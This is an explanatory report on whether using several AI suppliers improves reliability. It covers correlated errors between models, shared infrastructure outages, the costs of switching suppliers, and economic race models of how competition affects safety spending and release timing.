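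In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors are less correlated across different models than across copies of one, using AI agents that bet on the answers to questions. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of 40 copies was no more accurate than a single agent. Between different model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

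Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to *preference optimisation*, a late stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In one model family, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at this stage. But most of their tests used small open models, and none used a model above 70 billion parameters. They also used questions about common misconceptions, where models trained on the same internet text are especially likely to repeat the same falsehoods.

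The most recent of these studies, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), offers a way to choose a better backup. Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models from 20 providers, and measured how well two models' answers compressed together in a single file. If two texts are built in similar ways, a compression program can use patterns in one to shorten the other. Tieman and Markou corrected for the length of the answers and the characters in them, then checked whether the remaining difference predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

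Pairs of models whose answers were built more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, but the effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the effect is small partly because there is little diversity to choose from, even among 20 providers.

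The studies by Kim and colleagues, Spiro, and Begin and colleagues mostly cover models from 2024 or earlier. Tieman and Markou's September 2026 study includes newer ones, such as GPT-5.6, but it focuses on what predicts shared errors and doesn't give a single average correlation to use in the backup formula. None of the four covers models released since then, so we don't yet know how correlated the errors of today's leading models are.

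### Similar models or hard questions?

Two models with nothing in common can still fail together, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and that each model gets 5 percent of the easy ones and 55 percent of the hard ones wrong. Within each group, their errors are independent. Each model is then wrong on 30 percent of questions overall, and both are wrong on about 15 percent, compared with the 9 percent (0.3²) that would result if their errors were independent across all questions. The correlation between their errors is about 0.3.

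Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, use this to object to earlier studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues. Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found the same with a separate set of 27,842 questions. The median chance-corrected agreement between models was 0.498, but the median correlation was −0.018 after Zinner adjusted for difficulty.

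The adjustment can also hide real similarity. Researchers usually have to infer difficulty from the models' own results, by treating a question as hard if most models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the adjustment will attribute the shared failure to difficulty. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models. The models seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed on their own, but the correlation emerged as the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any set of answers look independent.

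The correlation before the adjustment is the one that matters to a deployer that wants a backup. If both models wrongly approve a fraudulent payment, the bank loses the money whether the cause was similar training or an unusually clever fraud. Knight and Leveson likewise said of their programs that the reason two of them fail on the same input doesn't matter for reliability in use.

The adjusted figure can help policymakers judge whether a different kind of supplier would help. If models fail together because they all learned from the same data, a supplier that uses different data could reduce the correlation. If they fail together because some questions are hard for any system, another supplier's model will probably do badly on those questions too. But many questions that are hard for language models are not hard for people, so a trained employee may be a better backup for those than a third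 model.

The correlation between models' failures can also change with conditions. Zinner found that severely conflicting instructions made models fail together about 4.3 times as often. A correlation measured on ordinary exam questions may therefore understate the risk of models failing together when a deployer most needs its backup, such as during a deliberate attack.

### Shared parts and shared inputs

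In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on how AI failures could spread between companies. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the report treats concentration and correlation as two separate ways for losses to spread. Both matter directly to insurers, which can cover many customers cheaply if their losses come at different times, but not if one weakness produces thousands of claims at once.

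The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes, so it is better evidence of what insurers worry about than of how large the risk is. It suggests watching for higher premiums and new exclusions as signs that AI risks are becoming uninsurable. There was little sign of new exclusions in August 2026. Insurers were then mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites.

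Competing AI suppliers can fail together when they depend on the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, but both routed website traffic through Cloudflare. On 26 December 2024, a power problem at a Microsoft data centre disrupted OpenAI's services. If a deployer bought OpenAI's models from OpenAI and used Microsoft as its backup, the same problem could have affected both suppliers.

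Other outages were limited to one supplier. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded the systems controlling its servers, and ChatGPT and the service that businesses use were down or badly impaired for about four hours. On 10 June 2025 a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and the problems lasted much of the day. A second supplier is most useful in outages like these, because there was no technical reason for either fault to affect Anthropic or Google.

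A deployer can also make failures more correlated by giving different suppliers' systems the same flawed data. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) asked eight AI systems to repair corrupted records, giving them either the same corrupted version or a different one each. The average failure rate was almost the same in both conditions, at about 59 and 60 percent. But all eight systems failed on 7.0 percent of records when they shared the corrupted version, compared with 4.6 percent when they didn't. These numbers are tentative because the data was artificial and the result missed the study's preset standard for confirmation. The mechanism is still plausible. If a bank gives two models the same out-of-date customer file, it can expect both to make mistakes about that customer.

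### What it takes to switch

Even if the second supplier is working, the deployer still has to switch to it. Software can redirect requests within seconds, but the other parts of switching are harder.

The deployer may need to rewrite its prompts, the instructions it sends with each request. A prompt that makes one model give short, cautious answers may make another refuse many questions. If the AI is an agent that looks up accounts or issues refunds, the deployer also has to connect those tools to the new model, which may require a different request format and use the tools at different moments. Many document search systems store documents as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. One supplier's embeddings usually don't work with another's, so the deployer has to process its whole archive again.

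Deployers also have to test the replacement model. A hospital can't assume that it will handle drug names as well as the old one, and has to repeat the tests whenever either supplier updates its model. Some deployers will need new security reviews and contracts before they can send customers' data to another company. None of this can be finished during a four-hour outage, so the deployer has to do it beforehand.

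The quality of this preparation can matter as much as the correlation between suppliers' outages. Suppose again that each supplier is down 1 percent of the time. If their outages are independent but the switch works only half the time, the deployer is without AI about 0.5 percent of the time. If the correlation is 0.3 and the switch always works, the figure is about 0.3 percent. In the first case, the deployer would gain more from practising the switch than from looking for a backup supplier less similar to its main one.

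The new supplier also needs enough spare capacity. On the morning of 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages. Some observers suspected that people locked out of ChatGPT had overloaded the other two, though nobody confirmed this. If they were right, one supplier's failure caused the others to fail without any shared component.

Having more suppliers helps because each needs less spare capacity to cover for one that fails. If two equal suppliers share the market, each must keep half its capacity idle to take over all the other's customers. With ten equal suppliers, each needs only a tenth idle. But idle chips are expensive, and a supplier gains little from holding them for its rivals' customers unless someone pays to reserve them. A deployer that wants guaranteed capacity in an emergency will probably have to buy it in advance.

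A deployer will only switch to a backup supplier if it knows that something is wrong. An outage produces error messages, but a model that gets worse may not. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers, and the company took weeks to find them all. A deployer with a perfect backup would have had no obvious reason to switch. To catch this kind of failure, a deployer would have to keep checking a sample of answers, for example by sending the same requests to both suppliers and having someone review the disagreements. That comparison would miss cases where both models make the same mistake.

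### How the Pentagon lost a supplier

A deployer can also lose a supplier whose systems still work. In early 2026 the US Defense Department was using Claude, including on classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Department said it would designate the company a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

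Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the department's classified networks, but the government allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. The military's Maven targeting system reportedly still ran on Claude when the war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the order. So even a very large customer with a willing replacement on the same day needed far longer to switch than an ordinary outage lasts.

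The cause here was a dispute over contract terms, so it did not matter whether Claude and OpenAI's models share technical faults. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because a rival was willing to accept an agreement that Anthropic was not. For other deployers, political risks may be much more correlated across suppliers. A European ministry with contracts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is well protected against a fault at one of them, but an American export ban could cut off all three at once.

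The case also complicates the argument that suppliers will be more careful if customers can switch. The Pentagon left Anthropic because the company insisted on limits it considered necessary for safety, and rival suppliers made leaving easier. The model's safety and reliability were not the reason.

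## Why might more rival developers spend less on safety?

A second AI supplier is a useful backup only if competition doesn't make both suppliers much less careful. Economists and philosophers have built models of AI races to work out when this would happen. Most of these models describe developers racing to be the first to build a very powerful AI, so they apply most directly to the risk of catastrophe and only partly to the risks from a bank's chatbot.

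### The first race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the first formal model of an AI race. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

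A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For companies, enmity is partly commercial. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, suggests enmity could be low if being first brings only a small advantage.

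In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that level, suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε:

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. The expected gain is ε × se/μ.
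- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, and no team wants to change its level of safety:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the chance is zero.

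When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. The risk rises because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens half the time against one rival but only a fifth of the time against four. At any given level of safety, a small cut raises its chance of winning by the same amount in both cases, so a team with more rivals has more reason to cut safety.

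Halving the enmity between teams to 0.5 removes the danger when there are two teams and reduces it to 60 percent when there are five. Doubling μ has the same effect, because a team gains less from skimping on safety when teams differ widely in capability.

### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

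| What each team knows | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when skimping on safety will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks, since it has little other hope of winning. People seem to do this too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who lagged behind in a race game took large risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader can take full precautions only when it is far ahead of the second team. When its lead is narrow, which is more likely with more teams, it has to give up nearly all of them.

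Extra teams can also reduce the danger, but only in limited circumstances. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, and this becomes less likely as more teams join. This effect dominates only when capability matters much more than skimping on safety (a high μ). At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only once μ exceeds about 3.8, where the chance of disaster is already down to about 5 percent.

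"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which teams can skimp on safety to finish first. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Adding teams does not raise the risk as long as μ, the importance of capability relative to skimping on safety in deciding who wins, is at least the number of teams times e, which measures how much each team minds a rival winning. With μ at 3 and e at 1, two or three teams all take full precautions, but a fourth raises the chance of disaster to 25 percent.

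Emery, Park and Trager (2022) showed in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the finding that public information makes a race riskier depends on tiny leads deciding the winner. If luck matters more, public information often makes the race safer than private information does, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard.

### The same resources split among more firms

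In Armstrong's model, a new team brings its own capability, so it increases both the industry's total effort and the competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates these two effects. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety.

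If a company with 100 units of computing power splits into four with 25 each, the industry has as much computing power as before, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. The original company had no rivals, so extra speed only brought forward the prize for developing AGI. Each of the four also gains by beating the other three to the prize, although this doesn't increase their combined earnings.

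Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each of them expects AGI to do it more harm than good. This sounds irrational, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 300. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins, then:

- Winning is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20.
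- Losing is worth 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 300 = −90.
- If nobody builds AGI, every firm gets 0.

Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while its rivals continue gets a payoff of −90, so it is better off trying to win. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the authors' university, that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had stayed out of the race, so each firm has little to lose by joining. This could explain why some AI company leaders warn about the technology while building it as fast as they can. But a leader who thinks their own company would be more careful than its rivals would behave the same way.

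Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI safer only when the number of firms is below the critical number. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous. This is probably because a firm with few rivals expects to gain from AGI and so spends part of any extra money on safety, while a firm that is racing only because others are has more reason to spend it on speed. A limit on each firm's computing power would therefore delay AGI however many firms there were, but with few firms it could also make AGI more dangerous.

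### A contest for the prize and a shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the race is due to each of two forces. One is the contest for commercial leadership, which a developer is more likely to win if it arrives early. The other is an externality, because a catastrophe caused by one developer's AI would make every developer lose everything, but each developer takes only its own loss into account.

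Gan's model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, which makes AI more capable. Each spends a fixed 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. They can therefore widen their safety margin only by delaying capability gains, which gives safety research more time to reduce the danger before AI reaches each new level.

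Each developer weighs the benefits of finishing a month earlier against the added danger. In Gan's baseline, getting its profits a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent to a developer, and the better chance of winning the prize is worth another 2.5 percent. If it counted all the harm it might cause, it would delay another month if that raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least about 2.75 percent of its current level. But with three developers, each counts only a third of that harm, so it delays only if the chance rises by three times as much, about 8.3 percent.

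A common rule that slowed all three developers equally would require only 0.25 percent. No developer would gain or lose a lead, and the rule would take the losses of all three into account.

| | Improvement needed to accept another month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
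| Externality but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest but no externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Both (a race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The 37 months in the third row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

In Gan's model, a race is 69 percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe than development under the common rule. This gap comes from the contest for a prize and from an externality, which is that each developer counts only a third of the harm. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap (63 points) if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if the externality is removed first. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because a developer that counts a third of the harm gives every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the harm, so the two forces multiply each other.

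Gan repeats the calculation for a race with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The contest's share is then 69 percent if Gan removes it before the externality and 20 percent if Gan removes it after. The average is 44 percent, so the externality is the larger force at this lower level of danger.

### How much of Gan's result is assumed

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies are inputs to Gan's model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, that the prize makes up half of the total value at stake, and that developers discount future profits at 3 percent a year. The model's main outputs are the 69 months and how much of the gap each of the two forces accounts for.

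Even that division depends heavily on the assumed speed. Gan chose, rather than measured, how much a lead helps a developer win the prize, using the value that makes three developers race at the assumed speed. The contest therefore accounts for any speed that impatience and the externality do not explain.

Developers may also be racing because they think the danger is much lower than 75 percent. Gan finds that if the chance of catastrophe in a race were below about 12 percent, developers would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate at 5 to 10 percent, though not specifically for such a rapid transition. Similar beliefs among developers would explain their speed without a contest. Rivalry would still matter through the externality, because at 10 percent a single developer would choose to go more slowly than three would.

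The common rule is also an extreme case. It almost stops capability research, and it maximises the developers' joint payoff without counting what customers lose by waiting. If the rule can delay the end of the period by no more than a year, the period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. That is still far below 75 percent, but it is less than half the improvement in the headline comparison.

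### Sharing findings

Another of Gan's results seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. Gan finds that if all developers immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, they would voluntarily slow down to the pace of the common rule.

There would be no contest, since nobody could get ahead. The externality would disappear too, because each developer's research would help all of them arrive sooner. A developer could no longer keep the whole benefit of its own speed while considering only a third of the harm.

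Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't use their rivals' work, whereas Gan's developers receive the work itself. A public leaderboard of AI models shows only how capable they are, so it could intensify a race that full publication would end.

Full publication is unlikely, however. A developer that publishes three months late has a three-month lead, and any research it keeps secret gives it a reason to speed up again. Gan also notes that published findings would reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

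### Does one developer have to win everything?

In Armstrong's model, the team in front wins the race, however small its lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes an even larger prize, with the winner gaining lasting military, political and economic dominance over the loser. The AI market doesn't currently look like this, because the leads the OECD measured usually lasted only a few months.

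In Gan's model, racing can be severe even when the contest is less decisive. In the baseline, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. But the result is sensitive to how much a lead helps. If it helps half as much, the period lasts 29 months instead of 18 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If it helps twice as much, the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. Emery and colleagues also find that races are generally more dangerous when small leads matter more.

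Today's short leads may be weak evidence of how long later ones will last. In a report on when a temporary lead in AI could become lasting, RAND, an American research organisation, warns against both overreacting to brief leads and overlooking the conditions that would make them last. For example, if AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. A market with little first-mover advantage now could then become more like Armstrong's race.

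### Does every new rival add danger?

Armstrong's model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but rivals' products could cause one too. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every developer has a product and that the least restrained developer determines the danger. It finds that going from one developer to two is dangerous, but that further rivals make developers more careful.

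The models differ mainly in how the number of rivals affects the danger from a developer's own carelessness. In Armstrong's simplest case, a team with four rivals has only a one in five chance that its own carelessness will matter. In Polborn's model, a developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the danger whether or not it wins, so having more rivals does little to reduce that added danger. But the developer also gains less from loosening its restrictions when it has more rivals, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat many rivals than one. The gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, and this factor falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.16 with five.

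The next table compares the chance of disaster in the three models.

| Number of developers | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan | Polborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 32% |

The first column of results uses Armstrong's simplest case, with μ and e set to 1. Polborn's figures come from his formula, assuming a contest that strongly favours the best product and a prize worth a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. The levels of danger depend on these choices, so only the direction of change is worth comparing. In all three models, danger increases greatly from one developer to two, but the results differ as more developers are added.

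Polborn's reassuring figures describe the safest equilibrium in his model, but the model always has another, in which every developer is as reckless as possible. The most reckless developer also determines how reckless the others are, so a new rival makes things worse if it cares more about winning than existing developers do.

Polborn's model also assumes that the danger is perfectly correlated across developers. A single unknown limit applies to all of them, so products with the same level of restraint are either all safe or all unsafe. Ten equally restrained developers are therefore no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. If the contest favours the best product less strongly than in the table, his formula gives a chance of catastrophe of 6.7 percent for two developers and 2.6 percent for ten. If each developer instead had an independent chance of causing a catastrophe at those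 rates, the totals would be about 13 and 23 percent, and ten developers would be more dangerous than two.

Emery and colleagues are less hopeful about losers' products. In their model of two developers, the danger depends on a weighted average of both developers' precautions. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions get more weight, because losers tend to be weaker developers that take fewer precautions, and because each developer can partly rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

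Gan's results also depend on how the model combines the danger from each developer. In the baseline, a new developer reduces the danger that each existing one contributes, so the industry's total stays the same if nobody changes speed. Gan also tries a version in which each developer contributes its full danger however many rivals it has. New rivals can then make each developer slow down, as in Polborn's model, but the total danger still rises with each developer added, from one up to five.

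### Do speed and safety always conflict?

In all these models, more safety hurts a developer's chances in the race. In Armstrong's model, each extra unit of safety lowers the developer's score by one unit. But a developer also puts resources into other things, and could move resources from those to safety instead.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a developer that moves computing power from its customers to safety research without slowing capability research. With the best timing, this transfer cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent in one case and from 25 percent to 14 percent in another. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research.

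This weakens the claim that a developer must be slower to be safer. But the paper deals with one developer under a regulator, so it doesn't address whether customers would leave for a rival that gave them more computing power. If they would, competition could force developers to trade safety against service instead of speed.

Requiring developers to spend more on safety can also encourage them to take more risk elsewhere. In Gan's race model, requiring every developer to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The chance would fall further if developers did not respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, the most the new requirement allows.

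For ordinary products, some safety work also makes the product better. A bank won't pay much for a chatbot that invents account balances, so testing for this helps a supplier compete. Other safety work, such as checking whether a model would help someone make a weapon, has no such commercial benefit. The race models describe this second kind of work much better than the first.

### How much applies to ordinary products?

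The race models also assume that a catastrophe hits every developer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, assumes that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Most failures of AI products don't hit every developer. If one supplier's hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants, its rivals stay in business and may even gain customers.

If a failure harmed only the supplier that caused it, one argument for racing would no longer apply. In the earlier example, a firm pursued a prize worth −20 because dropping out was worth −90. Dropping out would instead be worth 0, so the firm would leave the market. Suppliers of ordinary products therefore have no comparable reason to keep selling something they expect to lose money on.

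Competition can reduce safety spending because a supplier can gain at its rivals' expense while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a supplier could win $5 million in profit from rivals by moving some engineers from safety testing to new features, but the reduced testing would raise the chance of a $1 billion harm by one percentage point, an expected cost of $10 million. If the supplier is liable for a tenth of the harm, it expects to pay $1 million, so it moves the engineers.

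Its rivals have the same incentive and do the same, so each supplier ends up with roughly the customers it started with. Each is now $1 million worse off and imposes an expected $9 million of harm on other people. Customers do get the new features, which they may value. But a lone supplier would have no rivals to take profits from, so it would move the engineers only if the features brought in enough new business. A similar calculation applies to release dates, which Choi and colleagues study in a separate model.

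In this example, cutting the tests is profitable only because the supplier escapes most of the cost of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, cutting the tests would cost it $10 million to gain $5 million, which would not be worthwhile even under competition. The example does not require a single winner or a shared catastrophe.

For ordinary products, the number of suppliers probably matters less than Armstrong's model suggests. Gan's formula for dividing the prize can also describe market shares. If N equal suppliers share a fixed market, and each supplier's expected liability grows with its sales, the benefit of taking customers from rivals, relative to that liability, is proportional to (N − 1)/N. This is 0 for one supplier, 0.5 for two, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. The first few rivals therefore create most of the pressure to cut safety, and the AI market already has that many.

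## Does competition put AI products on the market too early?

The race models describe how much care suppliers take in building AI. A supplier that has finished a product must still choose whether to sell it now or test it further. Choi and colleagues model this choice and find that competition can make suppliers release too early. It can also make them release too late, because each hopes to learn from the other's release.

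### A supplier with no rivals

Suppose a single supplier has a product that may be unsafe and two periods in which to sell it. If it releases the product in the first period, everyone finds out whether it is safe. The supplier then keeps a safe product on the market and withdraws an unsafe one after it has done harm once.

If the supplier waits, it can test the product in the first period and release it in the second. A safe product always passes the test, but an unsafe one may pass too.

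The model uses these symbols, with all amounts of money in units of the profit that a safe product earns in one period:

- λ is the probability that the product is unsafe.
- C is what customers gain from a safe product in one period, beyond what they pay for it.
- D is the harm that an unsafe product does to society.
- L is the supplier's liability, the part of D that it has to pay.
- β is the probability that the test catches an unsafe product.
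- δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

Early release earns a profit in both periods if the product is safe, and costs L if it isn't, so its expected value is

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

Waiting earns a profit only in the second period, but the supplier pays L only if the product is unsafe and the test misses it:

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

Early release is better than waiting if

λ < 1 ÷ (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L)

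Higher liability and better tests lower this threshold, so the supplier waits at lower levels of risk. But if both periods count equally (δ = 1), a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe products never makes waiting worthwhile, so the supplier either releases the product immediately or never releases it.

For example, let λ be 0.2 and L be 4.5, with a perfect test and equal weight on both periods. Early release is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.8, so the supplier waits. The difference of 0.1 is the expected loss in the first period (0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1), because the second period is worth the same either way when the test is perfect. If the test caught less than about 89 percent of unsafe products, the supplier would release early, because the extra information from real use would be worth more than that loss.

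### How much of the harm should the supplier pay for?

Society gains 1 + C from each period of a safe product, while the supplier gains 1. Society loses D from an unsafe product, while the supplier loses L. The two will make the same choice if their losses are in the same proportion as their gains, which requires

L = D ÷ (1 + C)

The supplier should pay for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If customers gain as much as the supplier does (C = 1), the supplier should pay for half the harm, so its liability for a harm of 9 should be 4.5.

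Full liability would make this supplier too cautious. With a perfect test and equal periods, it would release early only if the risk were below 10 percent, although society would prefer early release at any risk below about 18 percent. If it paid for only a tenth of the harm, it would release early at any risk up to 53 percent.

Low liability also limits how much early release can be attributed to competition. In the example, a supplier that pays for a tenth of the harm releases its product early even with no rivals, so breaking up or merging its industry would not change the release date. Competition can bring a release forward only if a lone supplier would have waited. Choi and colleagues build this condition into their analysis of two suppliers by assuming that expected profit in the first period alone is negative.

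### Two suppliers and one market

A second supplier now has its own product, with the same probability λ of being unsafe. The correlation between the two products' risks is ρ, which runs from 0 to 1 like r in the backup formula. If λ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, there is a 72 percent chance that both products are safe, a 12 percent chance that both are unsafe, and a 16 percent chance that exactly one is safe.

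Suppliers that release in the same period split the market, profit and liability equally. If only one releases early and its product turns out to be safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other arrives. The first-mover advantage is the amount by which k exceeds one half.

The table continues the example with a perfect test. It gives one supplier's expected payoff over both periods, depending on what its rival does.

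| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover keeps 75% (k = 0.75)** | | |
| Release early | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Wait | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| **First mover keeps 60% (k = 0.6)** | | |
| Release early | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Wait | 0.37 | 0.44 |

When k is 0.75, a supplier does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. In this race to the bottom, both release early and get 0.39 each, although each would have got 0.44 if both had waited. A promise to wait would not help unless someone could enforce it, because each supplier would gain by breaking it.

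When k is 0.6, a supplier should release early if it expects its rival to, and wait if it expects its rival to wait, so the two can settle on either releasing early or waiting. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this case to the fear of missing out. A credible promise to wait would be enough to prevent early release, since neither supplier wants to do so alone.

The difference comes down to a simple comparison. With a perfect test, the gain from avoiding second place is

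δ × (probability that both products are safe) × (k − ½)

This gain is 0.18 when k is 0.75 and 0.072 when k is 0.6. A supplier's expected loss from releasing early is 0.1 if its rival waits, but only 0.05 if the rival also releases early, because the two then share the first period's expected loss. The gain of 0.18 is larger than either loss, while 0.072 is between them. With these numbers, both suppliers wait if the first mover would keep less than about 57 percent of the market, and both release early if it would keep more than about 64 percent.

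### Why being first might pay

The result depends heavily on k, and nobody has a good estimate of it for AI. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why it could be well above one half. Users' prompts and corrections help a supplier improve its model, which attracts more users. Unusual requests are especially useful because a supplier can't easily anticipate them before release. A supplier with a better model can also use it to develop the next one faster. Customers who have built a product into their work can't easily switch to another. And since each generation of leading models costs more to train, a market of a given size can support fewer suppliers, which favours those already in it.

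An early release also lets a supplier build a safety record. By the time its rival arrives, customers have seen the first product work safely, while the second may still carry some risk. Part of k can therefore be a reward for proven safety, so the first-mover advantage does not only encourage carelessness.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller advantage. Choi and colleagues cite work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data gives less of a lead if rivals can get similar data or if a model soon stops learning much from more of it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warned that a first-mover advantage in AI might be weak or nonexistent, which would make a race to the bottom less likely. The short technical leads that the OECD measured fit this view. But a supplier that loses its technical lead could keep its customers until their contracts end, and k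 measures customers rather than performance.

### Similar products make racing more tempting

In the model, suppliers have a stronger incentive to release first when their products are more similar. Being first helps a supplier only if its rival's product is also safe, because an unsafe rival product fails its test and leaves the whole market to the other supplier anyway. The more similar the products are, the more likely it is that a supplier with a safe product will face a rival that also has one.

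Suppose the first mover would keep 65 percent of the market. If the two risks are independent, the gain from avoiding second place is 0.096, just below the cost of 0.1, so both suppliers can still end up waiting. If the risks have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 0.108, which exceeds the cost, so both release early.

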